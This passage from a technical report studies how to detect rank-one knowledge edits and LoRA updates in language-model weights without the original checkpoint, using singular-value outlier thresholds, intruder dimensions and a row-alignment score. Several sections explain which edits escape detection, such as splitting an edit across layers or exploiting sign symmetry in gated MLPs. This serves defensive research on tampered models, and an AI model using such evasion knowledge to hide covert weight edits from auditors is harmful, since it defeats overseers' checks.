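Squaring the formula and multiplying out gives 1 + c + θ² + c/θ². Its minimum is (1 + √c)², the square of the bulk edge, and occurs when θ⁴ = c. The curve of outlier positions therefore touches the bulk edge exactly at the threshold (own derivation).

The 4,096 by 16,384 matrix from the previous section has c = 1/4, a bulk edge of 1.5 and a threshold of 0.707. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is 64, so an edit at the threshold has about 1.1% of the matrix's norm. This share is larger for smaller matrices, such as 1.8% for GPT-2 XL's 1,600 by 6,400 MLP output matrices (own calculation). If the entries have a different variance, the threshold and the edge scale together.

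An edit half the size of the bulk edge can produce a singular value beyond it because some combinations of rows that were already long in the random matrix also pick up part of the edit. At θ = 1, the edit lengthens the combination of rows given by a from 1 to √2 ≈ 1.41, which is still short of the bulk edge at 1.5. The largest singular value is the length of the longest combination with unit-norm weights, and mixing in some of the already long combinations raises it to 1.58.

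The directions of the outlier's singular vectors also follow from Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's formulas. The table applies them to the worked matrix (own calculation).

| Edit strength θ | Share of the matrix's norm | Largest singular value | Squared cosine with a (output direction) | Squared cosine with b (neuron direction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.3% | 1.51 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
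| 1 | 1.6% | 1.58 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 2.30 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 5.12 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

An edit just above the threshold produces a visible singular value, but the corresponding singular vectors are mostly noise. As the edit gets stronger, the output direction becomes clear sooner than the neuron direction because the hidden state has fewer coordinates. Youssef and colleagues found that the top component of a ROME-edited matrix nearly coincides with the edit, which suggests that those edits were well above the threshold. In the worked matrix, an edit needs a strength of about 10, or 14 times the threshold, for both singular vectors to reach a squared cosine of 0.99 with the edit's directions (own calculation).

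The formula holds in the limit of infinite size, and the transition is slightly blurred in a finite matrix. At θ = 0.75, the formula predicts an outlier at 1.5023, which about one in a hundred unedited random matrices of this size would exceed by chance. At θ = 0.8, it predicts an outlier at 1.510, which practically no unedited random matrix of this size would reach.

Spreading an edit over several layers, as MEMIT does, makes it harder to detect. If an edit of strength 3 were divided evenly across six layers, each layer would receive about 0.5, which is too weak to produce an outlier in the worked matrix (own calculation).

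These numbers may not carry over to a trained matrix, because they assume that the edit's directions are independent of the matrix and depend on the density of singular values near the edge of the spectrum. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that a positive threshold exists only if this density falls to zero at the edge, as it does in the Marchenko-Pastur law. If the singular values pile up at the edge, the threshold is zero, so any edit, however weak, produces an outlier in the limit of large matrices. In their extreme example, a random square matrix whose singular values all equal 1, an edit of strength 0.1 produces an outlier at 1.05.

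### Tests below the threshold

Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013) showed in *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data* that tests using the eigenvalues have some ability to detect a hidden direction below the threshold, which several researchers had treated as an absolute limit. They studied the same kind of data as Baik and colleagues, with real Gaussian samples and one hidden direction of variance 1 + h, and calculated the best performance that any test using the eigenvalues can achieve.

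Below the threshold, a test based only on the largest eigenvalue does no better than chance in the limit of large matrices. If it flags 5% of pure-noise matrices, it also flags 5% of matrices with a signal. A test that uses all the eigenvalues does better, because a weak signal slightly shifts the whole spectrum relative to the Marchenko-Pastur law, but its chance of error does not shrink to zero as the matrix grows.

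Such data amount to noise plus a rank-one matrix of strength √h, so h corresponds to θ² (my mapping). Substituting θ² for h in their formulas gives the best achievable detection rates at a 5% false-positive rate per matrix (my calculation).

| Edit strength as a share of the threshold | Largest singular value only | Whole spectrum, entry variance known | Whole spectrum, entry variance unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
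| 50% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| 70% | 5% | 10% | 7% |
| 90% | 5% | 18% | 12% |
| 99% | 5% | 35% | 28% |

An investigator with a real checkpoint doesn't know the noise variance, so the last column applies. The gain in that column is small until the edit is nearly strong enough to produce an outlier anyway.

Even this gain is probably out of reach for language models. The whole-spectrum tests detect tiny departures from the Marchenko-Pastur law, but training causes far larger departures in most matrices. To use such a test on a trained matrix, an investigator would have to know the spectrum that training alone would have produced, with an error smaller than the small shift that a single edit causes.

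### The threshold in a trained matrix

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, replaced the random matrix with the measured weights of real models. They were studying LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that keeps each weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A. LoRA adds γBA to W, where γ is a scale factor and BA has rank at most r, a chosen number. A ROME edit has the same form with r = 1, so the theory for the strongest component of a LoRA update also applies to a ROME edit.

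They start from an equation that holds exactly for any matrix and any rank-one change. Take W = Σ σᵢpᵢqᵢᵀ as before, and let x and y be the left and right singular vectors of W′ that belong to a singular value z, so that W′y = zx and W′ᵀx = zy. If z isn't a singular value of W, these equations can be solved for x and y. Taking the dot product of x with a and of y with b then gives

a·x = θ[(b·y)Fₐ(z) + (a·x)X(z)]

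b·y = θ[(a·x)F_b(z) + (b·y)X(z)]

where

Fₐ(z) = Σ (a·pᵢ)² z/(z² − σᵢ²)

F_b(z) = Σ (b·qᵢ)² z/(z² − σᵢ²) + (squared length of the part of b outside all the q's)/z

X(z) = Σ (a·pᵢ)(b·qᵢ) σᵢ/(z² − σᵢ²)

The two equations have a non-zero solution only if

(X(z) − 1/θ)² = Fₐ(z)·F_b(z)

Xie and Alanwar derive this condition, the secular equation, from a determinant identity; the derivation given here is this report's own. The condition can be checked on the small ROME example, where θ = 2, a = (1, −1)/√2 and b = (1, 1, 0)/√2. At z = 3.08, the larger singular value of the edited matrix, both sides equal 0.20. At z = 3.5, which is not a singular value, the left side is 0.23 and the right side is 0.13 (own calculation).

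To use the equation, one has to know the edit's directions relative to W. Xie and Alanwar remove this requirement by assuming that the directions are generic, as if drawn at random. Each (a·pᵢ)² is then about 1/m, each (b·qᵢ)² is about 1/n, and the terms of X(z) have random signs and cancel. What remains depends only on the singular values of W:

φ(z) = (1/m) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

D(z) = φ(z)·[cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z]

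and the secular equation reduces to D(z) = 1/θ². This is Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's condition, with a measured spectrum in place of a theoretical one.

D falls steadily towards zero as z moves up and away from the spectrum. A strong edit has a small 1/θ², which D reaches far from the bulk. A weaker edit needs a larger value of D and so an outlier closer to the edge. If D is too small even at the edge, there is no solution and no outlier. The threshold for a layer is therefore

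θ̄ = D(z₀)^(−1/2)

with z₀ just above the spectrum. For the random matrix in the worked case, D at the edge is 1/√c = 2, which gives the threshold of 0.707 again. An adapter crosses the threshold when its strongest component, γσ₁(BA), exceeds θ̄. The ratio θ̄/(γσ₁(BA)) is the factor by which the adapter would have to be scaled to reach that point.

The threshold can be sensitive to the choice of z₀. A real matrix has finitely many singular values, so the first term of φ(z) grows without limit as z approaches σ₁, and evaluating the formula exactly at σ₁ would give a threshold of zero for every matrix. Xie and Alanwar evaluate it at σ₁(1 + ε) and check how much the threshold changes as ε increases from 0.0001 to 0.03. For a synthetic heavy-tailed spectrum, the threshold rises from 0.53 to 1.01 and levels off. For another, with half of its singular values within 0.5% of the largest, it rises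 from 0.007 to 0.161 without leveling off, so the result mostly reflects the choice of ε.

On real matrices, the largest threshold over this range was typically 2.2 to 2.4 times the smallest in five of the seven base models, and 3.4 to 4.3 times in the other two. These ratios are well below 10, the limit set in advance for abandoning the calculation, but the thresholds remain uncertain by a factor of about two.

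Trained matrices also have natural outliers, so the edge that an edit must exceed can be defined in two ways. The full edge is the largest singular value. The bulk edge is the largest singular value left after a rule based on gaps in the spectrum removes isolated values from the top. Xie and Alanwar computed both and used the full edge for their main results.

### Intruder dimensions

To test the predicted thresholds, Xie and Alanwar counted an adapter as adding something new to a matrix when it produced an intruder dimension. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix whose cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a cut-off. A vector can meet this definition even though the original singular vectors span the whole space. For example, in 4,096 dimensions, a unit vector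 can have a cosine of just 1/64 with each of 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions.

Their procedure decomposes both matrices and checks the top ten singular vectors of the fine-tuned one for intruders. In LLaMA2-7B models fine-tuned on code or mathematics, LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to at least 256. At rank 2,048, the mathematics model had none. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights freely, almost never produced intruders, even with cut-offs of 0.6 to 0.9, which make it easy for a vector to count as an intruder.

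In a simple model by Shuttleworth and colleagues, an intruder arises when someone adds a random rank-one matrix stronger than the original matrix's largest singular value. An edit that strong does stand out, but weaker ones can too. In the worked random matrix, their condition requires a strength of 1.5, about twice the actual threshold of 0.707.

### How well the threshold predicts intruders

Xie and Alanwar trained 18 LoRA adapters, of rank 16 or 256, on seven base models. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B are standard transformers. Mamba-2.8b has no attention, OLMoE splits each MLP into 64 experts, and FLAN-T5-XL has an encoder and a decoder. For each adapted matrix, they multiplied the adapter by 25 factors spanning a hundredfold range and recorded the smallest at which an intruder appeared among the top ten singular vectors, with a cut-off of 0.5. They ran 9,840 of these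 single-matrix scans, having set the pass thresholds in their code beforehand.

The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured value for 82% of the matrices, above the pass mark of 70%. But a factor of two is a lenient standard, because thresholds within one adapter are similar. A constant set to each adapter's median measured threshold did as well, at 83%, though it isn't a usable method because finding it requires the scans it is supposed to predict. Xie and Alanwar call the prediction the weakest output of their theory.

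The ranking of layers is better evidence. Across the 14 adapters that had both layers with intruders at the adapter's normal strength and layers without them, the theory's predictions separated the two kinds with a mean AUC of 0.89. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen layer with an intruder scores higher than a randomly chosen layer without one, so guessing gives 0.5. Over the whole range of thresholds, the rank correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.66. Using the largest singular value as the threshold gave a higher correlation of 0.72, but placed only 71% of matrices within a factor of two.

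Real intruders also appear at lower strengths than the theory predicts, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. This was true for 22 of 24 adapters, six of which other people had trained. Xie and Alanwar trace the gap to two causes. First, the directions of a trained adapter are not random relative to the matrix. Using the measured directions of the strongest component in the calculation closed about half of the gap. Second, an adapter of rank 16 or 256 has many components, any of which may cross the threshold first. Allowing for this closed half of what remained. A ROME edit has a single component, so only the correction for direction could matter, and the size of that correction for ROME's directions is unknown.

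In a smaller experiment, closer to the case of a single edit, Xie and Alanwar built artificial updates, each with a norm of twice the threshold, for about 24 matrices of Qwen2.5-7B.

- An update concentrated in one component with a random direction produced an intruder in every matrix, at a median of half its full strength, exactly as predicted.
- When they aligned the update with the matrix's top singular vectors, no intruder appeared at any strength.
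- When they aligned it with directions from the bulk, a new outlier emerged at the predicted strength, but it never counted as an intruder because the original matrix already had singular vectors in nearly the same directions.
- When they spread the update over 16 random directions, intruders needed about three times the strength.

Outliers therefore differ from intruders, and a base-free test can detect only outliers. An edit that strengthens one of the matrix's existing top directions would enlarge a natural outlier without adding a new one.

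Natural outliers can distort calculated thresholds. In OLMo-2's attention output matrices, the largest singular value is 3.7 times the bulk edge before any fine-tuning. Thresholds calculated from the full edge were about three times too high for these matrices, and the rank correlation over all of OLMo-2 was only 0.33 to 0.39. Using the bulk edge raised it to 0.82. To create an intruder, an adapter therefore has to escape the bulk, but it doesn't have to outgrow the natural outliers. An investigator who sees only the spectrum has a harder problem, because a natural outlier can look like a strong edit. In a square random matrix, an edit would have to be about seven times as strong as the threshold to produce an outlier at 3.7 times the bulk edge (own calculation), and OLMo-2 has outliers of that size without any edit.

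The bulk edge gives thresholds that are somewhat too low, and the full edge gives thresholds that are too high. Their geometric mean was within a factor of two of the actual threshold for 98% of matrices. Xie and Alanwar chose this combination after seeing their own results, but it did just as well on the six adapters trained by other people, which hadn't influenced the choice.

### Why full fine-tuning rarely produces outliers

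The same theory explains the contrast that Shuttleworth and colleagues found between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the data they had used for LoRA. The weight changes were spread over roughly 385 directions per matrix in Qwen and 345 in Llama. Outside the original matrix's strongest directions, the largest component of the change had a median strength of 0.5% of the threshold in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama. It stayed below the threshold in all 420 matrices they examined. LoRA has to fit a comparable change into at most r directions, so each direction is stronger.

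Ordinary full fine-tuning shouldn't add outliers that look like edits, but adapters merged into the weights can, and they are a likely cause of false alarms. How often this happens varies widely between models. At rank 256, 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral-7B had an intruder, compared with none in OLMo-2.

### What is lost without the original weights

All of these results use the original matrix W. Xie and Alanwar compute their threshold from its singular values, and their prediction for a layer also requires the strength of the adapter. An investigator with only W′ knows neither the singular values of W nor the adapter's strength.

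The bulk is easy to recover. For a rank-one change, each singular value of W′ lies between two neighbours of the corresponding value of W:

σᵢ₊₁(W) ≤ σᵢ(W′) ≤ σᵢ₋₁(W)

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi use this standard inequality in their proof. The edit can move the thousands of values in the bulk only slightly. Since φ(z) averages over all of them, it hardly changes at points well above the bulk.

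The threshold is hard to calculate because the investigator must first decide whether the top singular value belongs to the original spectrum. Suppose the worked random matrix contains an edit of strength θ = 2, which produces an outlier at 2.30. If the investigator takes 2.30 as the edge of the spectrum and calculates the threshold from the remaining singular values, the result is 2, because the outlier's position satisfies D(2.30) = 1/θ². A threshold calculated this way always equals the edit's strength, so no edit would ever appear to exceed it. If the investigator removes the outlier first, the threshold comes out correctly as 0.707, but removing it assumes that it isn't part of the original spectrum, which is what the investigator is trying to find out (own derivation).

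The same calculation estimates how strong an edit would have to be to explain a given outlier. If that strength is far above what any known editor produces, the outlier is more likely to come from training.

The intruder criterion fails more completely, because its definition refers to the singular vectors of W. *Beyond LoRA* (2026) implements it as Shuttleworth and colleagues do, by decomposing the original and fine-tuned matrices and comparing their singular vectors. *VeFA* (2025) criticises the cosine measure because singular vectors can change places without the model having forgotten anything. It compares whole subspaces instead, but these also come from both sets of weights. Comparing the singular vectors of W′ with one another does not help, because they are perpendicular by construction. Each has a cosine of zero with all the others, so every one would count as an intruder (own derivation).

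An investigator with only the checkpoint could test a suspicious component by shrinking it and measuring the loss on ordinary text. If the loss rises, the component probably came from the original training. The idea is based on an experiment by Shuttleworth and colleagues, who shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix of a LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics with LoRA at rank 256. Shrinking these intruders to 30% of their original size lowered accuracy on the mathematics test by 0.1% and recovered a third of the general ability lost in fine-tuning. Shrinking an original singular vector of similar size instead made general ability worse. The check is only a suggestion, since Shuttleworth and colleagues knew in advance which components were intruders and didn't test the idea on knowledge edits.

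### An edit that removes an output direction

Some rank-one edits take something away. Suppose an editor wants the MLP never to write along a certain hidden-state direction d, a unit vector. The edit subtracts that part of every column:

W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

The change is a column, d, times a row, −dᵀW, so it has rank one, and its strength is the length of dᵀW. In the worked random matrix, this is about 1 for a typical direction, which is above the threshold of 0.707, but the edit produces no outlier at the top of the spectrum. Removing a direction from the matrix's output cannot lengthen that output, so no singular value can increase. The threshold formula doesn't apply because this edit's row vector is calculated from W and is therefore not independent of it (own derivation).

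The edit instead appears at the bottom of the spectrum. Since dᵀW′ = 0, the edited matrix has a singular value of exactly zero, with d as its left singular vector. An unedited random matrix with c = 1/4 has no singular values near zero, because the lower edge of its bulk is 1 − √c = 0.5. In the small ROME example, removing the direction (1, −1)/√2 from the original matrix leaves two identical rows, (0.5, 0.5, 1). The singular values change from 2.24 and 1 to 1.73 and 0.

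In a stored checkpoint, the smallest singular value is not exactly zero because the file rounds each weight. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounding errors would raise it to about 0.001 to 0.002 in the worked matrix (own calculation). This is still hundreds of times smaller than 0.5, and the corresponding left singular vector would give the removed direction almost exactly, without the original weights.

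The contrast is this clear only for elongated matrices, which MLP output matrices usually are. The bulk of a square random matrix reaches down to zero, so a tiny singular value is normal. Training can also produce small singular values, and Staats and colleagues found outliers below the bulk in one of Pythia's MLP output matrices. But an outlier produced by training at, say, half the bulk's lower edge would be easy to tell from a value at the level of rounding error.

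## Tests for rows pushed in one direction

A test on the largest singular value searches every direction in the matrix, so it misses edits below the detection threshold. Youssef and colleagues use a statistic that requires no search. They observed that a ROME edit in two older GPT models moves most rows of the MLP output matrix in the same direction, and reasoned that the rows of an edited matrix should be slightly more similar to each other than those of an unedited one.

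### The row-alignment score

The row-alignment score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of rows. For a matrix with n rows w₁, …, wₙ,

score = Σ cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) / (n² − n)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j. The score is 1 if all the rows are parallel and close to 0 if their directions are random.

Youssef and colleagues put one neuron in each row, so their GPT-2 XL matrix has 6,400 rows of 1,600 entries and is the transpose of W as defined earlier. The ROME update to this matrix is C⁻¹k times Λᵀ, which adds Λ multiplied by entry i of C⁻¹k to row i. Every row therefore moves along the same line, and the sign of its entry in C⁻¹k determines which way.

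In the small ROME example, the three neuron rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0). The cosines of the three pairs are 0, 1 and 0, so the score, their mean, is 0.33. The edit adds (1, −1) to the first two rows, and the score rises to 0.93. If the rows hold the hidden-state coordinates instead, the same edit pushes the two rows in opposite directions, and the score falls from 0 to −0.67 (own calculation).

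The score has a simpler form (own derivation). Scale each row to length 1, call the result rᵢ, and let s be the sum of these unit rows. Multiplying out the squared length of s gives

|s|² = Σ rᵢ·rᵢ + Σ rᵢ·rⱼ = n + (n² − n) · score

so

score = (|s|² − n) / (n² − n)

In the small example, the unit rows before the edit add up to (2, 1), which has squared length 5, so the mean pairwise cosine is (5 − 3)/6 = 0.33, as before. For GPT-2 XL, this method needs one sum over 6,400 rows instead of about 20 million cosines.

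### Why the detection threshold doesn't apply

Let R be the matrix of unit rows and e the all-ones vector divided by √n, so that e has length 1. Then s = √n·Rᵀe, and the score becomes

score = (|Rᵀe|² − 1) / (n − 1)

The score thus depends only on |Rᵀe|, where e is a unit vector that is the same for every matrix with n rows. The largest singular value is the maximum of |Rᵀa| over all unit vectors a. For 6,400 random unit rows in 1,600 dimensions, that maximum is about 3, while |Rᵀe| is within a few percent of 1. A weak edit that is easy to detect from |Rᵀe| can therefore be undetectable from the largest singular value.

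Suppose somebody adds 0.01 times the same unit vector to each of these 6,400 rows. This is a rank-one edit of strength 0.01 × √6,400 = 0.8. The detection threshold is 1.41, twice the 0.707 of the earlier worked matrix, because the entries have a variance of 1/1,600 instead of 1/6,400. The edit is below this threshold, so it leaves the largest singular value where it was. But it raises the average cosine by 0.01², or 0.0001. For a random matrix, the average cosine has a standard deviation of only 0.0000055, so the increase is about 18 standard deviations (own calculation).

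Statisticians have used the same quantity since 1919 in the Rayleigh test, which checks whether directions are spread evenly over a sphere. *Testing uniformity on high-dimensional spheres against monotone rotationally symmetric alternatives* (Cutting, Paindaveine and Verdebout, 2015) gives the statistic as the sum of the cosines over all pairs, times √(2p)/n, where p is the number of dimensions. For evenly spread directions, it follows a standard normal distribution when n and p are large, whatever their ratio. The statistic equals the row-alignment score times (n − 1)√(p/2), which gives the figure of 18. The paper also proves that no test that treats all directions alike has more power to detect weak clustering around one unknown direction, at least for a standard family of clustered distributions.

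For an edit of strength θ whose left direction has cosine α with e, the expected rise in standard deviations is

θ²α²√(p/2)

With 1,600 dimensions and α = 1, an edit needs a strength of 0.33 to reach three standard deviations, less than a quarter of the detection threshold (own calculation). Onatski and colleagues' limits for weak signals don't apply here because they cover tests that use only the singular values, and the score also uses the left singular vectors.

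The score's weakness is that it depends on α. If half the rows move by +0.01 and half by −0.01, the edit still has strength 0.8, but its left direction is perpendicular to e. Pairs of rows that move the same way gain 0.0001 and pairs that move opposite ways lose 0.0001, so the average doesn't change. If 80% of the rows move one way and the rest move the other way by the same amount, α is 0.6 and the score rises by about 6.5 standard deviations instead of 18 (own calculation).

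The Rayleigh test has no power, at any signal strength, when directions cluster equally around both ends of an axis (Jiang and Pham, 2025, *Detecting non-uniform patterns on high-dimensional hyperspheres*). The Bingham test, which adds up squared cosines, is optimal for that case. Squaring removes the signs, so opposite directions don't cancel.

The Bingham test doesn't help with weak edits. The sum of squared cosines over all pairs of rows, including each row with itself, equals the sum of the fourth powers of R's singular values, so the Bingham test is a test on the spectrum and has the same limits as other such tests. In the worked example with half the signs reversed, the edit raises the Bingham statistic by about 0.05 standard deviations. To raise it by three standard deviations, the edit would need a strength of about 2.2, and an edit that strong would already have produced an outlier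 (own calculation).

### Scores after ROME edits

Youssef and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with ROME. They used the 31 of CounterFact's 34 relations, such as "was born in" or "is the twin city of", that had at least 200 facts, and kept 100 successful edits for each. Each edited matrix contains one changed fact, which gives 3,100 edited matrices per model.

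The first test used the update alone. In both GPT models, more than 80% of the update's rows pointed the same way. In Llama 3, the rows split about evenly.

The scores follow the same pattern. The table shows the mean score over each relation's 100 edits, for the relations with the lowest, middle and highest means. The comparison with the random baseline is this report's own calculation.

| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 |
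|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons × hidden-state coordinates | 6,400 × 1,600 | 16,384 × 4,096 | 14,336 × 4,096 |
| Update rows pointing the same way | over 80% | over 80% | about 50% |
| Score before editing | 0.000091 | 0.000194 | about 0 |
| Standard deviations above the random baseline, before editing | 16 | 144 | about 0 |
| Mean score after editing, lowest relation | 0.0055 | 0.0016 | −0.0000005 |
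| Mean score after editing, middle relation | 0.0074 | 0.0020 | −0.0000004 |
| Mean score after editing, highest relation | 0.0179 | 0.0053 | −0.0000003 |

Youssef and colleagues highlight the extreme cases, in which editing raises the score more than 175-fold for the "twin cities" relation in GPT-2 XL and more than 25-fold for the "named after" relation in GPT-J. For the median relation, the edited score is about 80 times the original in GPT-2 XL and about 10 times in GPT-J.

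A single edit probably inflates the 25-fold figure. In that relation, the mean score is 0.0053, but the standard deviation is 0.0255. One edit with a score of about 0.26 among 99 ordinary ones would produce both numbers. Without it, the mean would be about 0.0028, or 14 times the original score. Two other GPT-J relations, with standard deviations of 0.021 and 0.015, also seem to include one extreme edit each (own calculation).

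In Llama 3, the edited scores are negative for every relation, but even the largest in magnitude is only about a third of the standard deviation that random rows would give. Youssef and colleagues report no significant increase.

A repeat of the experiment with 15 relations from YAGO, a different knowledge base, showed similar trends. This supports the claim that the effect doesn't depend on which facts the editor changes. Both experiments used the same models, so the repeat isn't evidence that the effect holds in others.

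The real edits were also so strong that they provide little evidence about how the score performs on edits below the detection threshold, where it would be most useful. Since |Rᵀe| can't exceed the largest singular value of R, a score of 0.0074 in GPT-2 XL means that R has a singular value of at least 7.0, and a score of 0.0020 in GPT-J means at least 5.8. A random matrix of either shape has a largest singular value of about 3, so these edits would have produced outliers in a random matrix as well (own calculation).

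### The score as a base-free test

The 175-fold and 25-fold rises compare each edited matrix with the same matrix before the edit, which an investigator without the base model doesn't have. They also exaggerate the difference between the matrices, because the starting score is so close to zero. Even a score of 0.0179 corresponds to an average angle of about 89 degrees between rows. A test's usefulness depends on how far the edited score lies outside the range of scores for unedited matrices.

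Random matrices are a poor guide to the range expected in unedited matrices, as they are for spectra. A test calibrated on random rows would report with complete confidence that the clean GPT-2 XL and GPT-J matrices had been edited.

Youssef and colleagues plot the scores of edited MLP output matrices beside those of unedited ones from all layers, and find the edited ones easy to distinguish in the GPT models. This comparison is closer to what an investigator can do, since the other layers are in the checkpoint, but it has three gaps.

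- The plotted scores for edited matrices are averages over a relation, while an investigator has a single matrix. For "was born in" in GPT-2 XL, the mean is 0.0074 and the standard deviation is 0.0031. Neither number shows how many of the 100 edits ended up close to the unedited layers.
- Youssef and colleagues set no cut-off and give no false-positive rate, either per matrix or per checkpoint. The clean matrices come from the same three models that they edited, so the experiment can't show how often some other clean model has a layer with a high score.
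- They report the score only for ROME edits in these three models, although the same paper also edits Qwen2.5-7B and uses other editors, including MEMIT, for different experiments.

MEMIT would be a harder test. If a typical ROME edit in GPT-J were divided evenly over six layers without changing its directions, the score in each layer would rise by 1/36 as much, or about 0.00005, because the rise is proportional to the square of the edit's strength. That is still 37 standard deviations of the random baseline, but it only raises the clean matrix's score from 0.000194 to about 0.000244 (own calculation). Whether this rise is detectable depends on how much the score varies between clean neighbouring layers.

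### Why the signs differ between models

Youssef and colleagues trace the missing effect in Llama 3 to the even split in the update but don't explain the split. It can be explained by a symmetry of gated MLPs (own derivation).

In Llama's MLP, each neuron's activation is its up-projection value times its gate value. Multiplying a neuron's row in the up-projection by −1 therefore flips the sign of its activation, and multiplying its row in the output matrix by −1 as well cancels that change. The model still computes exactly the same function, so the sign of each neuron is arbitrary.

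Training doesn't favour either sign, because the initial weights are symmetric around zero and the usual optimisers treat a weight and its negative alike. A trained model is therefore as likely as the same model with the signs of any set of neurons flipped. Flipping a neuron also flips its entry in C⁻¹k, so the signs of these entries behave like independent coin tosses. With 14,336 neurons, the share of rows moving one way should almost always be within one percentage point of 50%, which fits the even split that Youssef and colleagues measured.

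If this argument is right, the score should fail for ROME edits in any model with a gated MLP of this kind, including Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The argument applies to every editor that calculates its update from the model's own activations, and it also explains why the unedited Llama matrix scores about 0.

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J have no gate, and their activation function, GELU, doesn't have this symmetry. It maps large negative inputs to nearly 0 and leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged. The signs in these models can therefore be mostly positive or mostly negative, but the lack of symmetry doesn't guarantee that they will be.

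The lean may come from GELU, though this is conjecture. GELU turns every negative input into a small negative output, never below about −0.17, so if most neurons are inactive at a given token, most entries of the key k are slightly negative. An update built from such a key would push most rows the same way.

One objection is that ROME uses C⁻¹k instead of k. The derivation of ROME in *CoRect* (2026) shows that C is computed without subtracting the mean key, so multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the part of k that all keys share, which is the part with the common sign. The measured share of over 80% shows that the rows still lean in one direction, but not why. Counting the signs of k and C⁻¹k for a few hundred subjects in GPT-J would settle this with little compute.

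The difference between the models may also come from the editing settings. Youssef and colleagues took their Llama 3 settings from EasyEdit, a library of editing methods, whereas ROME's developers had already tuned the method for the GPT models. If the symmetry argument is right, Llama 3 should show an even split under any reasonable settings, so editing a second gated model with different settings would help distinguish the two explanations.

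The same conjecture could explain why the clean GPT matrices score above the random baseline. As shown earlier, training repeatedly adds updates along the average key. If most entries of the average key have the same sign, each update moves most neuron rows in the same direction, just as an edit does. A clean ungated model with more of this kind of training could then score high.

### Choosing a better direction

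The all-ones vector is a sensible choice when an investigator knows nothing about the edit, but a list of suspect subjects allows a better choice. With neurons in the rows, the left direction of a ROME edit is C⁻¹k scaled to length 1, where k is the subject's key and C is computed from the keys of ordinary text. Keys are the inputs to the layer's MLP output matrix, so a single edit to that matrix leaves both k and C unchanged. The investigator can therefore calculate the direction from the suspect checkpoint, apart from small differences due to the random prefixes that ROME averages over.

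In the orientation used in the earlier sections, the edited matrix maps this direction, b, to Wb + θa, where a is the direction of Λ. The squared length of this output is about |Wb|² + θ², regardless of the signs of b's entries. For a random matrix, the test would be as sensitive as the row-alignment score is when every row moves together, and it would also work for gated models (own derivation).

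This is an untested suggestion. A trained matrix responds more strongly to some keys than to others, so the investigator would have to compare the suspect subject with many unrelated ones. A fact the model learned well in training might also stand out. The test needs a list of subjects but not the relation or the new answer, which the prompt-based classifier of Youssef and colleagues requires at least in part.

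## Changes confined to a few weights

A knowledge editor spreads a small change over a whole matrix. Overwriting one or a few weights leaves a different kind of trace, which other tests are better suited to detect.

### Sparse changes and low-rank changes

A sparse change alters few entries of a matrix. A low-rank change is a sum of a few products, each a column times a row. Adding δ to a single entry is both sparse and low-rank. This change equals a column with one non-zero entry times a row with one non-zero entry, so it has rank one and its edit strength is |δ|.

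Adding 1 to two entries of the small matrix used earlier is sparse, but it no longer has rank one:

```
change = [ 1  0  0 ]
         [ 0  1  0 ]
```

If k altered entries share no row or column, the change has rank k, and its nonzero singular values are the sizes of the individual alterations. If all k entries lie in one row or one column, the change has rank one, and its only nonzero singular value is the square root of the sum of the squared alterations.

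A ROME edit has rank one but is usually dense, because each entry of the change is an entry of Λ times an entry of C⁻¹k, and few of these are zero. In the 4,096 by 16,384 random matrix from the earlier sections, an edit of strength 2 produces a clear outlier at 2.30. The edit cannot be found by looking at individual weights, though, because it changes a typical weight by only 0.00024, which is 3% of the weights' standard deviation (own calculation).

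### How large one weight must be

A single altered weight, by contrast, is easier to detect by its size than by the matrix's singular values. If the rest of the matrix is Gaussian, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's threshold still applies, because a Gaussian matrix has no preferred directions and it doesn't matter that the edit lies along one row and one column. The altered weight therefore needs a size of 0.707 to push a singular value past the bulk edge, which is about 91 times the other weights' standard deviation of 1/128.

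In units of the weights' standard deviation, the threshold is c^(1/4)·√n = (mn)^(1/4), the fourth root of the number of weights in the matrix. The largest weight expected by chance grows far more slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number. The table lists both figures for three matrix shapes (own calculation).

| Matrix | Number of weights | Size that only 1 random matrix in 100 exceeds anywhere | Size needed for an outlier |
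|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 × 6,400 (GPT-2 XL) | 10 million | 6.1 standard deviations | 57 standard deviations |
| 2,048 × 8,192 (OLMo-1B) | 17 million | 6.2 | 64 |
| 4,096 × 16,384 (worked matrix) | 67 million | 6.4 | 91 |

Sorting the weights by size thus finds an alteration 9 to 14 times smaller than the spectrum can reveal, and it takes seconds.

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* proves the weaker result that a weight larger than the bulk edge always produces an outlier. Such a weight makes its column longer than the edge, which has the same effect as an unusually long row. The paper treats the edge, which is 1.5 in the worked matrix, as the exact threshold for outliers, but the true threshold is about half as large.

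Checking single weights loses its advantage when an edit changes enough of one row. Changing 200 weights in the same row by 0.05 each makes a rank-one edit of strength 0.707. Each altered weight is then about as large as the largest that chance might produce, and if more weights in the row are changed, checking the spectrum works better (own calculation).

### The shuffling test

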